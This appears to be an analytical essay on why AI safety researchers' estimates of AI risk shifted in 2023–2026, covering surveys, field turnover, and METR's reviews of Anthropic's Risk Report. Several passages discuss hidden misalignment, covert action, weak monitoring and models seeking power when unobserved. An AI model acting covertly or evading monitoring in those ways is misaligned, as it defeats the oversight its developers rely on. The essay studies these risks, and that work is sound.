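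Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their RL training after the incidents. She writes that the incidents and apparently faster progress persuaded some researchers and company leaders that AI development should slow down soon. One of them, Christiano, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

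| Researcher | Change | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Alignment is somewhat easier | His own failed forecast about RL |
| Hubinger, 2025 | Less risk from text prediction alone | Model behaviour that he had predicted |
| Leike, 2025–26 | From nervous to more optimistic than ever | Model behaviour in audits |
| Garriga-Alonso, 2025–26 | Alignment is much easier than expected | Smooth progress and high costs |
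| Dalrymple, 2026 | Extinction risk falls from 40–50% to 5–8% | Models more aligned than he had anticipated |
| Christiano, 2026 | Loss of control could come very soon | Incidents and faster progress, by Cotra's account |

Everyone in the table cites something that happened, and nobody mainly cites a new argument. This may partly reflect how people describe a change of mind, since most of the arguments had been available for years and can't easily explain why someone changed their mind in a particular month. Failed forecasts and model behaviour also overlap as reasons, since Dalrymple was surprised only because he had expected something worse. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, though he still thinks much will break down once models are far beyond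 people.

Alarming statements do not always reflect a change of mind. In September 2026 Hubinger made headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In 2024 he had already put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from a single cause at more than 20%. The two figures are hard to compare because a catastrophe need not kill everyone, but they don't suggest that he had become more worried.

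### An hour of argument

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares measured how argument without new evidence affected people's views on AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of roughly 180 people completed matching surveys before and after.

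In the surveys, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Respondents who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
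| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the experts' opinions moved less. The experts may have been stubborn, or they may have already known the arguments, which would be a good reason to change their minds less on hearing them again. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, who was an author of the study.

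The downward movement among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for it, comparing the rate that best fits the data, a 100% chance of moving down, with a 50% chance. That is 1² / 0.5² = 4, and any two people who moved in the same direction would have produced the same ratio. Averaging over every possible rate, instead of choosing the best one afterwards, gives (1/3) / (1/4), or about 1.3. The same correction cuts the ratio for the whole audience from 3,734 to about 590, so the overall rise is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

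The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, without being shown an experiment. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so other audiences might react less. Still, an hour with one speaker moved them far more than eight weeks of argument moved the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. If newcomers are this easy to persuade, a fast-growing field could change its views mainly through who joins and whom they hear first.

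### Newcomers and departures

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific ideas win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These outsiders mostly came from other fields and had not been the scientist's established rivals. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

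This suggests that a prominent person can keep new ideas out of a field without persuading anyone, because outsiders are reluctant to enter. It may not apply well to alignment, where the best-known early figures are still alive and outsiders arrived anyway once language models made the subject relevant to their work.

Alignment has grown fast enough for newcomers to matter, however. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Suppose 80% of the original 300 held the first-try belief and never gave it up, while only 20% of the 300 newcomers held it. The share of believers in 2025 would be

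(0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 300) / 600 = 50%

Support for the belief would have fallen by 30 percentage points without anyone changing their mind. Turnover among researchers could therefore explain much of the decline since the 2010s, and the surveys can't rule this out.

Turnover is a poor explanation for the changes within 2026. A field that doubles in three years grows by about 19% in nine months, at which point newcomers make up 16% of it. Unless many people left, newcomers could have shifted the share holding any view by at most 16 percentage points between January and September. At least some of the change came from existing researchers, since everyone in the table above had worked on AI safety before changing their mind.

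Departures can hide changes in researchers' opinions. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he had become optimistic. In September 2026 another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic because of fears about safety. A survey of people still working in the field or at the company would miss both of them, and it might make a field that had become more optimistic look pessimistic because the optimists had left.

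### Agreement for different reasons

People can also agree on a conclusion for reasons with very different implications. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the remaining misalignment.

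In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

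An example with invented numbers shows why the reasons behind an estimate matter. One reviewer thinks a model has a 2% chance of being badly misaligned and, if it is, a 50% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Another puts these figures at 20% and 5%. Both therefore estimate a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the next model is no better aligned but both reviewers give it an 80% chance of being capable enough, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 1.6% and the second's to 16%. Before the new model appeared, a survey of total risk alone would have shown the two reviewers in agreement.

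The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In November, METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed a different section. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

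### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking people for their reasons is not a reliable way to learn what those reasons were. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and the explanations they sincerely gave could not have been correct.

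Researchers who change their minds about AI may find it hard to tell why, because between 2023 and 2026 they saw new models, changed jobs and heard their colleagues' opinions shift. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that working at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, distorts employees' forecasts. He accepts that these employees have repeatedly predicted AI's capabilities better than he did, but thinks they overestimate how much AI will speed up its own improvement. He may be right about the social pressure, but pressure from colleagues could also explain the scepticism of people outside the companies.

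The 2025 audits can explain why Leike's worry of early 2025 faded, but not his original optimism. He had already told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2023 interview that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". He also leads a team whose work the audits measure, so he knows the evidence unusually well but has an unusually strong stake in it.

A reason is more credible if the person committed to it beforehand. Hubinger's reduced estimate is the best example here, since he had argued for the result in 2023 and put a number on the danger in 2024. His largest estimate, 20–25% for RL on long projects, has not yet been tested in this way. When he wrote, he thought developers had done little of that training but were clearly moving towards it. If they do much more of it and the resulting models don't seek power even when they think nobody is watching, that estimate should fall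 too.
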